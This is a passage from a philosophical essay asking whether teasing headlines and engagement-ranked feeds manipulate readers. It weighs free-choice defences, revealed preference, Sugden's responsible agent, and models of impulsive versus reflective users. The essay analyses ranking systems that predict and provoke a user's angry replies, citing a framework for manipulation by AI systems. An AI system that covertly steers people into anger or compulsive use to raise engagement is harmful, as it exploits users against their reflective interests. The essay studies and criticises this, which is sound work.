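Graff therefore sets aside the question of whether to call such influence manipulation, and proposes that it is pro tanto wrong because it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk when the company could have refrained. Likewise, a housing company whose neglected building collapses on its tenants is in the wrong whatever it intended. This may well be the better basis for regulating platforms, but it is little help in judging a single click. Graff treats autonomy as a feature of a whole life and says that how a person spends a single evening makes little difference to it, so a single furious reply at lunch must make even less.

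Before reaching this view, Graff considers a proposal by Pepp and colleagues that doesn't require intention. They hold that something counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps explain why it occurred. Graff objects that we often cannot explain the outputs of deep neural networks. But we may be able to explain a ranking without explaining the model's predictions. Perhaps nobody can say why the model gave the nurse an 8% chance of replying to the sneer, but that prediction and the weight on replies explain why the sneer outranked the library story.

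Another option is to stop looking for a single test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate four dimensions:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people in a certain way would raise the reward the system gets in training.
- **Intent:** whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This doesn't imply that it has a mind.
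- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition they discuss, whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted.

A system trained to win replies has an incentive to provoke the nurse. Its intent is doubtful under single-step optimisation, because choosing the item with the highest predicted response hardly resembles planning. The influence is fairly covert, because she cannot see why she was shown the post. The harm is real but small. Carroll and colleagues add that a system cannot make anyone addicted in one step, and that optimising over longer horizons gives it more opportunities to manipulate.

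An engineer could change the incentive, or a regulator could demand less covertness, without settling what manipulation is. But none of the four dimensions is easy to measure. For example, people may not know what is influencing them, and asking whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen argues in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. It is instead a cluster concept, whose examples resemble the clearest cases more or less closely. A metaphor that Cohen calls "mechanification" unites these examples. To see an influence as manipulation is to see one person as operating another like a mechanism.

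The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six features that make the metaphor more apt. Cohen does not score them, but rough scores show how the account applies to the two cases that were most difficult for the Mistake Account. In the table, 0 means the feature is absent, 1 means it is partly present and 2 means it is clearly present.

| Feature | Kept promise | Baited anger |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to influence in a mechanical way | 1: the editor left out "Eastfield" to get taps | 1: the company wanted replies, perhaps not anger |
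| Getting into the target's head | 1: the headline raises a question for everyone | 2: the system used a prediction about this nurse |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | 0: curiosity at lunch is hardly a weakness | 1: the sneer draws on her loyalty to colleagues |
| Lack of transparency | 0: she can see what is missing | 2: she cannot see why the post reached her |
| Unwanted effects on the target | 0: she loses a minute and learns something | 2: she loses her temper and her lunch break |
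| Departure from what people expect in the situation | 0: readers expect headlines to tease | 1: she expects rude posts, but not ones picked to provoke her |
| **Total out of 12** | **2** | **9** |

The gap would remain despite some disagreement. Even if we decide that the company had no relevant intention, baited anger still scores 8. This is an advantage over accounts that rely on a single condition, because the result no longer depends entirely on what the company intended or how angry the nurse should have been. A high score isn't in itself a criticism, since Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad.

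The scores weight every feature equally, which Cohen's account doesn't require. Someone who thinks intention matters far more than the other features could give the two cases much closer scores. No score marks the point where manipulation begins, because Cohen holds that influences lie on a continuum without clear boundaries. An editor could therefore use the account to rank the sneer above the library headline, but not to decide whether a headline scoring 5 is acceptable.

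Predicting how people will respond does not by itself treat them as mechanisms. The food agency, for example, may estimate how many people will respond to each wording of its notice. The metaphor therefore needs care, even though a formula that multiplies the nurse's chance of replying by a weight does seem to treat her as a mechanism.

The last feature in the table makes influence look less manipulative the more people expect it, so a platform that baited its users every day for years would gradually lower its score. Perhaps the relevant expectation is about how others ought to treat us, and bad treatment doesn't lower that. But then we would have to know what a platform owes the nurse before we could fill in that row.

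## The reply that people are given what they choose

A platform could answer that it owed the nurse a choice and gave her one, since she could have scrolled past the sneer. The editor of the library headline could likewise say that nobody had to open the story and that those who did got what they chose. This reply is about whether anyone wronged the reader, so it could succeed even if the hook was manipulative.

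Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The reader clicked freely.
2. What a person freely chooses is what she wants at that moment.
3. Supplying what a person wants at that moment does not wrong her.

So winning her click through a momentary impulse does not wrong her.

Nobody threatened the reader, and she could have scrolled past without losing anything. If she had no wish at all to open the story, it is hard to explain why she tapped on it. And we don't usually think a shop wrongs its customers by selling them what they ask for.

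The argument doesn't imply that someone will be glad she clicked, or that clicking was good for her, so showing that she later regretted it doesn't refute the argument. Evidence that people often dislike what they click on counts against the stronger claim that clicks reveal what people want on reflection.

A careful defender would not use the argument for the plumber headline, because the article didn't contain what the reader tapped to find out. The argument fits the library story much better. Surprisingly, it also fits baited anger much better, because the nurse wanted to answer the stranger and the app gave her a box to type in.

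### Zuckerberg's testimony and the verdict

Mark Zuckerberg used similar reasoning in February 2026, when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked him about Meta's goals for how long people spent on its platforms. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* mentions a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise that time by 12% the next year. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he replied that the company had since moved away from such goals to focus on usefulness. He called it a "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable, because they find it useful.

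Anyone who defends a product by pointing to how much people use it must assume that people use something more only if it is valuable to them. This doesn't follow from the plausible claim that people use something more if it is valuable. Lanier had asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive, and Zuckerberg answered that he didn't think that applied.

On 25 March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors, who were not unanimous, awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over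 users' social media addiction* (2026). Los Angeles has had no second verdict, and the next trial there ended during jury selection when Snap, the last defendant, settled with two other young plaintiffs, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

The case was about addictive design and a young user, not about single clicks. The plaintiff, Kaley, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications for years of compulsive use. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, because a 1996 American law, Section 230, protects companies from liability for what other people post. But the case shows how much the reply depends on people choosing freely, and few would say without hesitation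 that a nine-year-old who is on social media all day does so.

### From revealed preference to the responsible agent

Economists and philosophers have given the reply more careful support. Samuelson's theory of revealed preference formalizes the step from what people choose to what they want. If someone's choices are consistent, an economist can represent them as a ranking of options. Roughly, choices are consistent if a person who takes x when she could have had y never takes y when she could have had x. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that the method is also attractive on liberal grounds. An economist who derives people's interests from their choices is being modest about how much an outsider can know about what is good for them.

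In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith charged that advertising creates the wants it satisfies. He compared its target to a man assailed by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash another. The philosopher Robert Arrington defended advertising against this charge in 1982, arguing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative, but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

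A headline is in effect an advertisement for an article, and people can usually ignore it. In the Upworthy experiments, about 99 of every 100 people shown a headline did not click. But a low click rate doesn't show that the people who did click were treated fairly, since a swindle wrongs its victims even if it fools only one person in seventy.

Revealed preference runs into trouble when choices conflict. Suppose the reader chooses sleep over the library story at ten in the evening and the story over sleep at midnight. Her choices no longer yield a ranking, so we can't cite the ranking to show that she got what she wanted. The economist Robert Sugden has tried to defend markets without assuming that people are consistent. His opportunity criterion is that more options are better for a person, whether or not her preferences are coherent. If A and B are sets of options,

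A ⊂ B ⇒ B is better for her than A

B is better than A if it contains everything in A and something more. We don't have to work out which option she really prefers. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this with choosing a pension at thirty. A person can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether at seventy she will want a world cruise, a carer or a home for stray dogs.

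In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden explains why someone with unstable preferences would accept this standard by describing an ideal he calls the responsible agent. She regards whatever preferences she will act on in the future as her own, even if she can't predict them and now wishes they were different. She doesn't feel obliged to explain her private choices to other people, and she doesn't complain to them about the results. On this view, the tap at midnight is as much her own choice as her decision two hours earlier to go to sleep.

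Sugden contrasts this with a view he finds in much of behavioural economics, that each person has an inner rational agent who deals with the world through an error-prone psychological shell. Economists who accept this view treat what the inner agent would choose as what the person really wants. Sugden objects that they have never explained how this agent reasons, and that psychology gives us no grounds for believing it exists.

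His view supports the reply better than revealed preference does because it is compatible with so much of what the critics say. The editor made the reader curious, her curiosity would have faded, and on another night she would have gone to sleep. A responsible agent can accept all of this and still say that opening the story was her own doing.

### Disapproval as evidence of manipulation

Some defenders of free choice add that critics call a choice manipulated when they merely dislike it. Sarah Skwire made this charge against *Phishing for Phools* (2015), a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Kling explains in *Phools and Their Money* that economists usually presume a transaction between consenting adults leaves both better off. Akerlof and Shiller argue instead that markets naturally lead clever sellers to exploit people's weaknesses. They define "phishing" as getting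 people to do what serves the phisher's interest and not their own. In *What if economists applied their own theories — to themselves?*, Brenner (2015) quotes their opening claim that people "do not choose what they really want".

Skwire suspects that Akerlof and Shiller infer manipulation from choices that seem to them too irrational to explain any other way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she accuses them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" and belong to a lower social class. Critics of headlines could show similar contempt. A critic who stays up until one o'clock with a long essay about Rome may think of that as reading, but see a victim in someone who stays up with pictures of a 1990s film star.

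Her warning is sound, but it applies only to critics who start from the choice. We can test whether a critic does so by keeping the technique and changing what it leads to. The plumber headline would have misled readers just as badly if it had led to an excellent article on pension reform, so a critic who objects to the headline should object in that case too. The charge of contempt also has little force when the complaint comes from the person who clicked, and the nurse may be the first to say that the app manipulated her.

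### In what sense she clicked freely

On Sarah Buss's view, the reader could have clicked freely even if the editor manipulated her. In a 2005 paper, which the encyclopedia discusses, Buss points out that manipulation typically presupposes that the target will make her own choice. The editor of the plumber story needs readers to decide to open it. Buss argues that manipulation does not undermine the target's autonomy if it leaves the choice with her.

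She also argues that autonomous people would not rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is cultivating romantic love, which often involves manipulative behaviour and may require it, since two people who disclosed every motive on a first date might not go on a second.

Those who think manipulation does threaten autonomy can reply that a person needs more than the power to choose. A false belief leaves her able to choose but less able to achieve what she has chosen. The reader of the plumber headline chose to find out about an astonishing discovery, and tapping the headline could not achieve that. They can also say that the manipulation an autonomous person would agree to, as in romance, is not the wrongful kind. This seems right, but it helps the editor of the library story, since many readers would probably agree to some teasing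 in headlines.

Sugden's account of autonomy supports the reply less than it may appear to. He rejects Frankfurt's idea that people act autonomously only if some higher-order judgment endorses what they do. For Sugden, autonomy is a person's sense of being in control of her actions. He argues that ordinary psychological mechanisms govern all our choices, so their influence doesn't show that we lack autonomy. But someone deceived by a headline can feel entirely in control as she taps, and so can the nurse as she types. If autonomy is only a feeling of control, the fact that they still have it doesn't show that nobody wronged them.

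A patient who signs a consent form because her surgeon misled her about the risks has made a choice, and nobody forced her to sign. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can still invalidate her consent, in which case the surgeon may not rely on it. Similarly, a reader who could have scrolled past clicked freely in a weak sense, but she clicked freely in a strong sense only if nothing, such as manipulation, kept her choice from justifying what others did.

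Nearly every click is free in the weak sense, but so is the misled patient's signature, and the surgeon still wronged her. A choice that is free in the strong sense would do much more to clear the editor, but a defender can't assume that the reader made one, because that is what critics and defenders disagree about. The argument looks stronger than it is because we tend to accept that the reader clicked freely in the weak sense and then reason as if she had also clicked freely in the strong sense.

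An editor, unlike a surgeon, doesn't need anybody's consent. Newspapers may show people headlines without asking. But if that is why the editor did nothing wrong, the reader's choice to tap is irrelevant to the argument.

### Objections to the responsible agent

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), Christian Schubert objects that Sugden's standard assumes a responsible agent who rejects any kind of self-constraint, and he doubts that many people would want to be like that. Real people set limits on themselves, partly to guard against strong passing emotions that can overwhelm their deliberation. The reader does this if she sets her phone to lock the news app at eleven.

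In his reply to Schubert, Sugden first denies that responsible agents endorse their future whims blindly. They leave future decisions to their future selves, who may deliberate carefully. He then turns to public policy, which he designed the criterion for. The reader may lock her phone, but the state would have to decide whether to enforce her limit against her later wishes. A competitive market will not enforce it, because it will tend to supply locks to people who want them and ways around the locks to people who have changed their minds. In some cases, then, a limit will hold only if the law forbids a transaction that both sides want at the time.

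But Sugden also concedes that some people would choose to have others enforce limits on them, for example to counter "transient impulses to consume harmful and addictive products", and that a theory based on what people would agree to has to take account of this. He thinks such cases are exceptional, though in his later response to critics he calls his doubts about how often people recognise self-control problems in themselves "perhaps too casual". The concession probably doesn't cover someone who clicks on a story about a library at lunchtime, since the story is neither harmful nor addictive, but it could well cover a reader who has tried for months to stop scrolling in bed.

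Thoma agrees that crediting people with hidden, perfectly consistent preferences is psychologically implausible, but denies that we must therefore stop asking which option is better for someone. She defends a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who discard choices that clearly rest on a mistake and look for agreement among the rest. Under this method, one option is better for a person than another if, in the remaining choices, she never takes the second when the first is available. If those choices still conflict, the method leaves the question open.

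Thoma's interpretation of the method relies on a distinction between ends and means. People start from basic concerns and work out, sometimes badly, which option serves those concerns. A choice can therefore be a mistake by the person's own standards, even if there was never an inner agent who chose better.

Bernheim illustrates this with Norma, who chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. Someone had told her that it contains pears and that the red box contains apples, but she misremembers. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one. Sugden accepts that in some cases like this it may be unobjectionable to say that the other box was better for her. The plumber headline closely resembles Norma's case, except that the editor caused the mistake by mislabeling the article.

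Sugden resists going further because he thinks that basic concerns depend on context as much as choices do. He cites Daniel Kahneman's observation that whatever we are thinking about seems more important than it is. A reader may care which library will close while she is looking at the headline, but hardly care ten minutes later, and Sugden sees no neutral standpoint from which to call either attitude a mistake.

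If he is right, neither critics nor defenders of the library headline can appeal to what the reader really cares about. The moment she taps is just one more context, and we learn no more about her real concerns from it than from the moment ten minutes later when she has forgotten the story.

### Sellers who obscure what they offer

Sugden defends "suitably regulated" markets and gives an example of regulation he could accept. Most people would probably admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew an insurance policy. Sugden says they might then reasonably approve of a regulator that decides which clauses matter most and requires insurers to make those clauses noticeable.

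Sugden won't extend this to fuel economy rules for cars. Cass Sunstein supports such rules because he thinks buyers pay too little attention to running costs, even when a label displays them. Sugden replies that this argument works only if buyers themselves believe they neglect those costs. On his view, people have to acknowledge an error before anyone may correct it for them.

That condition would sort headlines fairly well. Readers can't inspect an article before opening it, and most would presumably admit that headlines sometimes fool them, so they would have reason to welcome a rule that headlines must match their articles. Fewer would admit that opening the library story was a mistake. Once she had calmed down, the nurse might say that she answers strangers more often than she would like. She would then be acknowledging a self-control problem, which Sugden regards as rare.

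The opportunity criterion may itself count against the library headline. If the headline includes "Eastfield", the reader learns the name immediately and can still open the article to find out more. Otherwise, she has to spend a minute on the article to learn it. Including the name lets her use that minute for something else, and removes only the option of remaining ignorant. Sugden could answer that a rival outlet is free to print the name and win over readers who dislike teasing headlines. But outlets compete for clicks, and in the Upworthy tests adding detail lost clicks far more often than it gained them.

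A reader might vote for a rule against teasing headlines and still tap on them. Sugden accepts that people can want different things as voters and as shoppers. He addresses his advice to people as shoppers, but says that neither set of preferences has more authority than the other. A publisher who says the reader's taps show she didn't mean her vote is claiming more than Sugden does.

### Whether a choice can justify the presentation that produced it

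If a roofer breaks a tile on a neighbour's house at night and offers to repair it in the morning, she may freely hire him and he may do the job well. Her choice permits the repair, but it doesn't excuse him for breaking the tile. It can be innocent to supply what someone wants even if it was wrong to make them want it.

The editor of the library story also created a want and then satisfied it. The claim that giving a person what she wants doesn't wrong her applies to the article, but the critic objects to the headline. The comparison with the roofer is unfair to the editor in one respect, because the neighbour had a right to an undamaged roof, while the reader had no right not to be made curious. Teachers and novelists make people curious as part of their work. The roofer example therefore shows only that a person's later choice can't settle whether creating the want was wrong.

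The reply is also circular. Suppose the reader would tap the teasing headline but scroll past one that named Eastfield. If her tap shows that the teasing headline was acceptable, then scrolling past would have shown equally well that the informative one was. Whichever headline the editor used, her choice would count as approval of it, so we can't use that choice to determine which one the editor should have used.

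Upworthy's editors compared the versions of a headline and picked one based on clicks. No visitor made that comparison, so an editor who runs such a test and announces that readers chose the teaser is misdescribing what happened.

Sugden's responsible agent can accept this. She gives up complaints about how her choices turn out, but she can still object to how others presented the options. Sugden also doesn't claim that a voluntary transaction wrongs nobody. He is advising citizens about what markets do for them, and he says he isn't trying to answer questions about what matters morally. His work gives a legislator a good reason not to restrict the library headline, but it doesn't show that the editor did nothing wrong.

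### A breach of some other right

If the reader's choice doesn't settle whether someone wronged her, critics still have to say what the wrong was. Sophie Gibert's Reductive View, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. The plumber headline fits this view easily, because people plausibly have a right not to be deceived. The objection is then that the editor deceived the reader, and calling the headline manipulative adds no further objection.

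The library headline is harder to condemn on this view. A critic could propose a right not to have one's curiosity aroused for profit, but nobody would believe in it except to condemn headlines. The encyclopedia makes a similar, more general point. Gibert has to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right, and that we have independent reason to think those rights exist.

For the nurse, the best candidate may be a right over how information about her is used. The system used her past behaviour to predict that the sneer would draw a reply. Such a right has support outside this debate, and it would explain why baiting her into anger seems worse than writing a headline for everybody. But it would also count against an app that used the same records to show her a concert by her favourite band. To separate the two cases, we would have to say that she objects to the purpose and not to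 the use of her data, and that objection seems to rely on the idea of manipulation again.

Patricia Greenspan makes the more flexible suggestion that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and these terms vary. A subscriber who pays a newspaper for news about her city could fairly object that it withheld the name of the branch, but someone browsing a site famous for teasers has much less to object to.

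Cohen rejects even a presumption against manipulation, claiming that it is "not even typically bad". He argues that it seems bad because we think of the most extreme examples. On his account, soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go smoothly is also manipulation.

However, Cohen's examples ease dealings between people, often to everyone's benefit, whereas the inflated parasite warning does not. Manipulation could be mostly harmless in general and still be mostly harmful when it is used to compete for clicks.

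Gibert and Cohen could both agree with the reply's conclusion that the library editor wronged nobody. But their reason would be that she infringed no right or did nothing bad, so the conclusion would hold whether readers tapped or scrolled past.

### Whether one click can be a wrong

A pro tanto wrong doesn't have to be serious. It only has to give the person doing it some moral reason to do something else. Taking a stranger's pen is wrong in this sense, though it's too minor to report to the police. If deceiving people is pro tanto wrong, publishing the plumber headline slightly wrongs each reader it deceives, even though a critic may hesitate to call it wrong to take up a minute of someone's lunch break.

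The size of the loss can't be the whole explanation. According to the encyclopedia, hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, since people can object to manipulation that was good for them. This also raises a doubt about Noggle's explanation that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. A mistake that wastes a minute hardly matters, yet a reader may still be annoyed afterwards that someone manipulated her.

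The number of readers matters more to the editor than to any one reader. If a million people lose a minute each to the plumber headline, they lose about 694 days between them, and the editor could have written a more honest headline in a few seconds. That is a strong reason to write the more honest one, even though each reader's complaint is tiny. If no reader has a complaint about the library headline, its large readership gives no reason against it and may even favour the editor, since a million people had a question answered.

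Whether any reader of the library story has even a tiny complaint depends partly on what kind of practice headline writing is. On a view that the encyclopedia credits to Marcia Baron, manipulation is presumed wrong, and where that presumption holds, there is a moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. The presumption may not apply to teasing headlines, just as it doesn't apply in the theatre, at least for readers who know the convention and enjoy it. In that case the editor had no moral reason to include "Eastfield". For a subscriber who only wants the news, the presumption may still hold, which would give the editor a slight moral reason to print the name.

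The nurse has more to complain about because she lost more than a minute. She spent her break angry and said so in public. If she asks the company why it showed her the post, it can't answer that she wanted to reply, because she didn't want to until she saw the post.

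## What a click shows about what a person wants

The nurse's reply is good evidence that she wanted to answer the sneer when she saw it. But a platform that ranks posts by replies also treats her reply as evidence that she wants to see similar posts. People can click freely, and want to click at the time, without wanting more of the same.

### Two headlines and a hundred readers

Suppose an editor tests two headlines for one story, showing each to 100 readers, and then asks everyone who clicked whether they were glad they had.

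| Headline | Clicks | Welcomed | Regretted | Welcomed minus regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

An editor who wants the most clicks picks A, which got 8 to B's 5. If a welcomed click counts +1 and a regretted one −1, A scores −4 and B scores +3, so B is better for readers. Without the follow-up question, the editor would have only the click counts and couldn't rule out that all eight of A's readers were delighted.

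B scores higher than A even if a wasted minute matters less than a useful article. If a regretted click counts −r, A scores 2 − 6r and B scores 4 − r, so B is ahead even when r is zero. In other cases, the value of r can change the result. A headline with twelve clicks, half of them regretted, scores 6 − 6r, which beats B only if r is below 0.4. Click counts don't show how bad a wasted minute is, so somebody has to judge that.

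The numbers are invented. The Upworthy experiments can't show how many real headlines resemble A, because the site recorded clicks but not whether readers were glad they had clicked.

### When longer visits are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, but she is hoping he will put it somewhere else. In the paper's model, the platform, like the host, only wants to make people happy, and advertising money is left out. The platform's mistake is to infer what people want from how much they consume.

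In their model, a person looks at one item after another, and two systems share control of whether she continues. An impulsive system reacts to the item in front of her. A reflective system looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as her real ones. Four quantities describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the same time, such as finishing her lunch.
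- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system, so that she goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective system is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only if the last item did not hook her. She sees one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which makes p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) extra items on average. Each extra item costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives the expected length of a visit, T, and its expected value to her, S:

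T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system foresees all this, so she doesn't open the app at all if S would be negative.

Increasing p makes T larger and S smaller. The table shows the effect for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. Its last column gives the share of items she sees while the reflective system is still interested.

| p | Items per visit | Value of the visit to her | Share of items she still wanted |
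|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | – |

A platform that gradually made its content more moreish would see her visits grow from two items to six, and could easily think she was enjoying it more. At six items, her visits are as long as they can get and worth nothing to her. If the platform makes the content any more moreish, she quits. Whatever the starting values, if only p changes, visits are longest at the point where S reaches zero, because she keeps coming while S is above zero and a higher p lengthens her visits.

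The platform can't detect this from the length of visits. A visit of five items is worth 1 to her if q is 0.5 and p is 0.75, but 10 if q is 0.8 and p is zero, because then she wanted all five. A single tap is also ambiguous. In the row where p is 0.75, a tap picked at random from her history more likely than not brought her something she no longer wanted.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as a well-told story might. In their model, making such content more moreish can help users up to a point and then starts to hurt them. Engagement can also mislead a platform when no content is moreish. For example, people may sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered them a short one. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, choosing whatever people use most comes close to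 choosing what is best for them.

A platform should find out what kind of content it has before it relies on engagement. It could survey a small number of people after their visits and check whether longer visits leave them more satisfied or less. It could also insert a reminder to take a break, since people who leave as soon as they see one were probably staying on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted use, because a person who never opens the app regrets nothing.

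The model assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the real ones, and it gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive system takes in the extra items. Sugden, who defends people's choices even when they are inconsistent, would reject that assumption. If the user enjoys the extra items, counting each as a pure loss is too harsh.

### Recovering reflective preferences from choices

A platform might still learn what people want on reflection if it watched them choose from different sets of options. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, propose a simple model in which the reflective system makes the choice with probability α and always picks the best option. Otherwise the impulsive system chooses at random, favouring options with more pull. If w(x) is the pull of option x, then

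probability of choosing x = (1 − α) × w(x) / (total pull of all options) + α if x is the best option

Suppose α is 0.3, so a reader chooses on reflection 30% of the time and otherwise on impulse, in proportion to each headline's pull. She can choose between a teasing headline with a pull of 3 and a plain one with a pull of 1, which she prefers on reflection. She picks the teasing one 52.5% of the time and the plain one 47.5%. Adding a dull third headline, also with a pull of 1, lowers the teasing headline's share to 42% and the plain one's only to 44%, so the plain one is now ahead. The dull headline takes some of her impulsive choices, but all her reflective choices still go to the plain one. If she had always chosen on impulse, the teasing headline would have stayed ahead.

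Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from every pair and every trio of options are enough to work out α, the pull of each option and the reflective ranking. Behaviour can therefore sometimes reveal what people want on reflection. But the method requires α to stay the same across sets of options, which seems unlikely for someone who reads the news at lunch and again at midnight. It also requires far more varied evidence than a count of clicks on one headline.

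### The cost of steering a feed

People who dislike what a feed has inferred about them may be able to correct it by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile.

In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and once they start she listens for a long time. Her reflective system determines whether she accepts a suggestion, and her impulsive system determines how long she listens. The app suggests whatever it predicts will keep people listening longest. To get calm music, she has to refuse the singer's songs often enough that the app predicts more listening time from calm music. But each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have got some value from.

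Let b be the reward she gets from calm music and a the smaller reward she gets from the singer. Suppose that enough other listeners prefer the singer for the app to suggest the singer by default. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the number of suggestions she looks ahead is greater than

b / (b − a)

If b is 10 and a is 5, she must look more than two suggestions ahead. If a is 8, she must look more than five ahead, and if a is 9, more than ten. So steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one.

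If the singer is worth anything to her, the threshold is always above one. A listener who judges each suggestion on its own merits will therefore accept every song by the singer, and the app will keep suggesting them. Each time she says yes, her decision about that song is reasonable. But anyone who read her history as a ranking would wrongly conclude that she prefers the singer to calm music.

Shirali also finds that steering is easier when users can send a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose the app adds a "not interested" button. If b is 10, a is 8, the effort of pressing the button counts as 1, and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. These results apply to idealised users who know exactly what each kind of music is worth to them, and to an app that knows how each type of user behaves. Real listeners know less about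 both, so steering is probably harder for them.

### What people say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected each person's top ten tweets from the ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

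Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement therefore partly reflected what they said they wanted, though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. But people rated the algorithm's choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent ones, and those choices expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). We should therefore trust engagement least when content baits people into anger.

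Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The new top ten were less angry than the algorithm's ten and less hostile to political opponents, but mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People may sincerely want a feed like that, but we can't assume that their stated preferences are wiser or kinder than their clicks. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, though, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

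Facebook had asked people about clickbait much earlier. El-Arini and Tang (2014) report in *News Feed FYI* that people in an initial survey preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. But they also say that posts with clickbait headlines tended to get many clicks, and so rose in the feed. They don't give the number of people surveyed or the exact question, so the 80% is only a rough indication. It also concerns headlines in general, and someone who prefers informative headlines may still be glad she opened a particular teasing one.

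Facebook began to take into account how long people stayed away after clicking a link, and how many liked, commented on or shared it compared with how many clicked it. If people came straight back, the company inferred that they had not found what they wanted. This would flag the plumber headline if readers gave up on the article quickly. But the reader of the library story also came back within a minute, because that was all the time she needed to learn that Eastfield was closing. A reader who checked the batch number on her peanut butter would be back even sooner.

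The change helped, but Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) reported that two years later pages were still relying on clickbait headlines and people were still asking for clearer ones.

### Limits people set for themselves

In a 2022 experiment that Brown summarises, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a way to set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Nobody paid the participants to use the limits, but 78% set ones that constrained them and kept using them through the last weeks of the experiment. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This evidence avoids an objection that a defender of clicks could raise against surveys, that nobody gives anything up by ticking a box.

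A person who limits her own phone use is also making a choice, and she gives something up to do it. If choices reveal what people want, this choice counts along with the taps it prevented. Setting a limit on one's own phone is less drastic than having others enforce one, but 78% is still a large share for something Sugden suspects few people need.

The experiment can't show which minutes of phone use people wanted to cut. Someone who sets a limit of an hour a day may value nearly everything she reads in that hour and regret only what comes after it. The offer of a limit may also have led some participants to think they should want one. The experiment is good evidence that people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, but weak evidence about any particular headline.

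### Welcomed views and hate-watches

In Brown's example, the viewer who stopped at a video for twelve seconds may have been watching it with contempt. The system would still recommend more of the same. Brown argues from such cases that ranking systems can't use behavioural signals, such as clicks and viewing time, to learn what people want on reflection.

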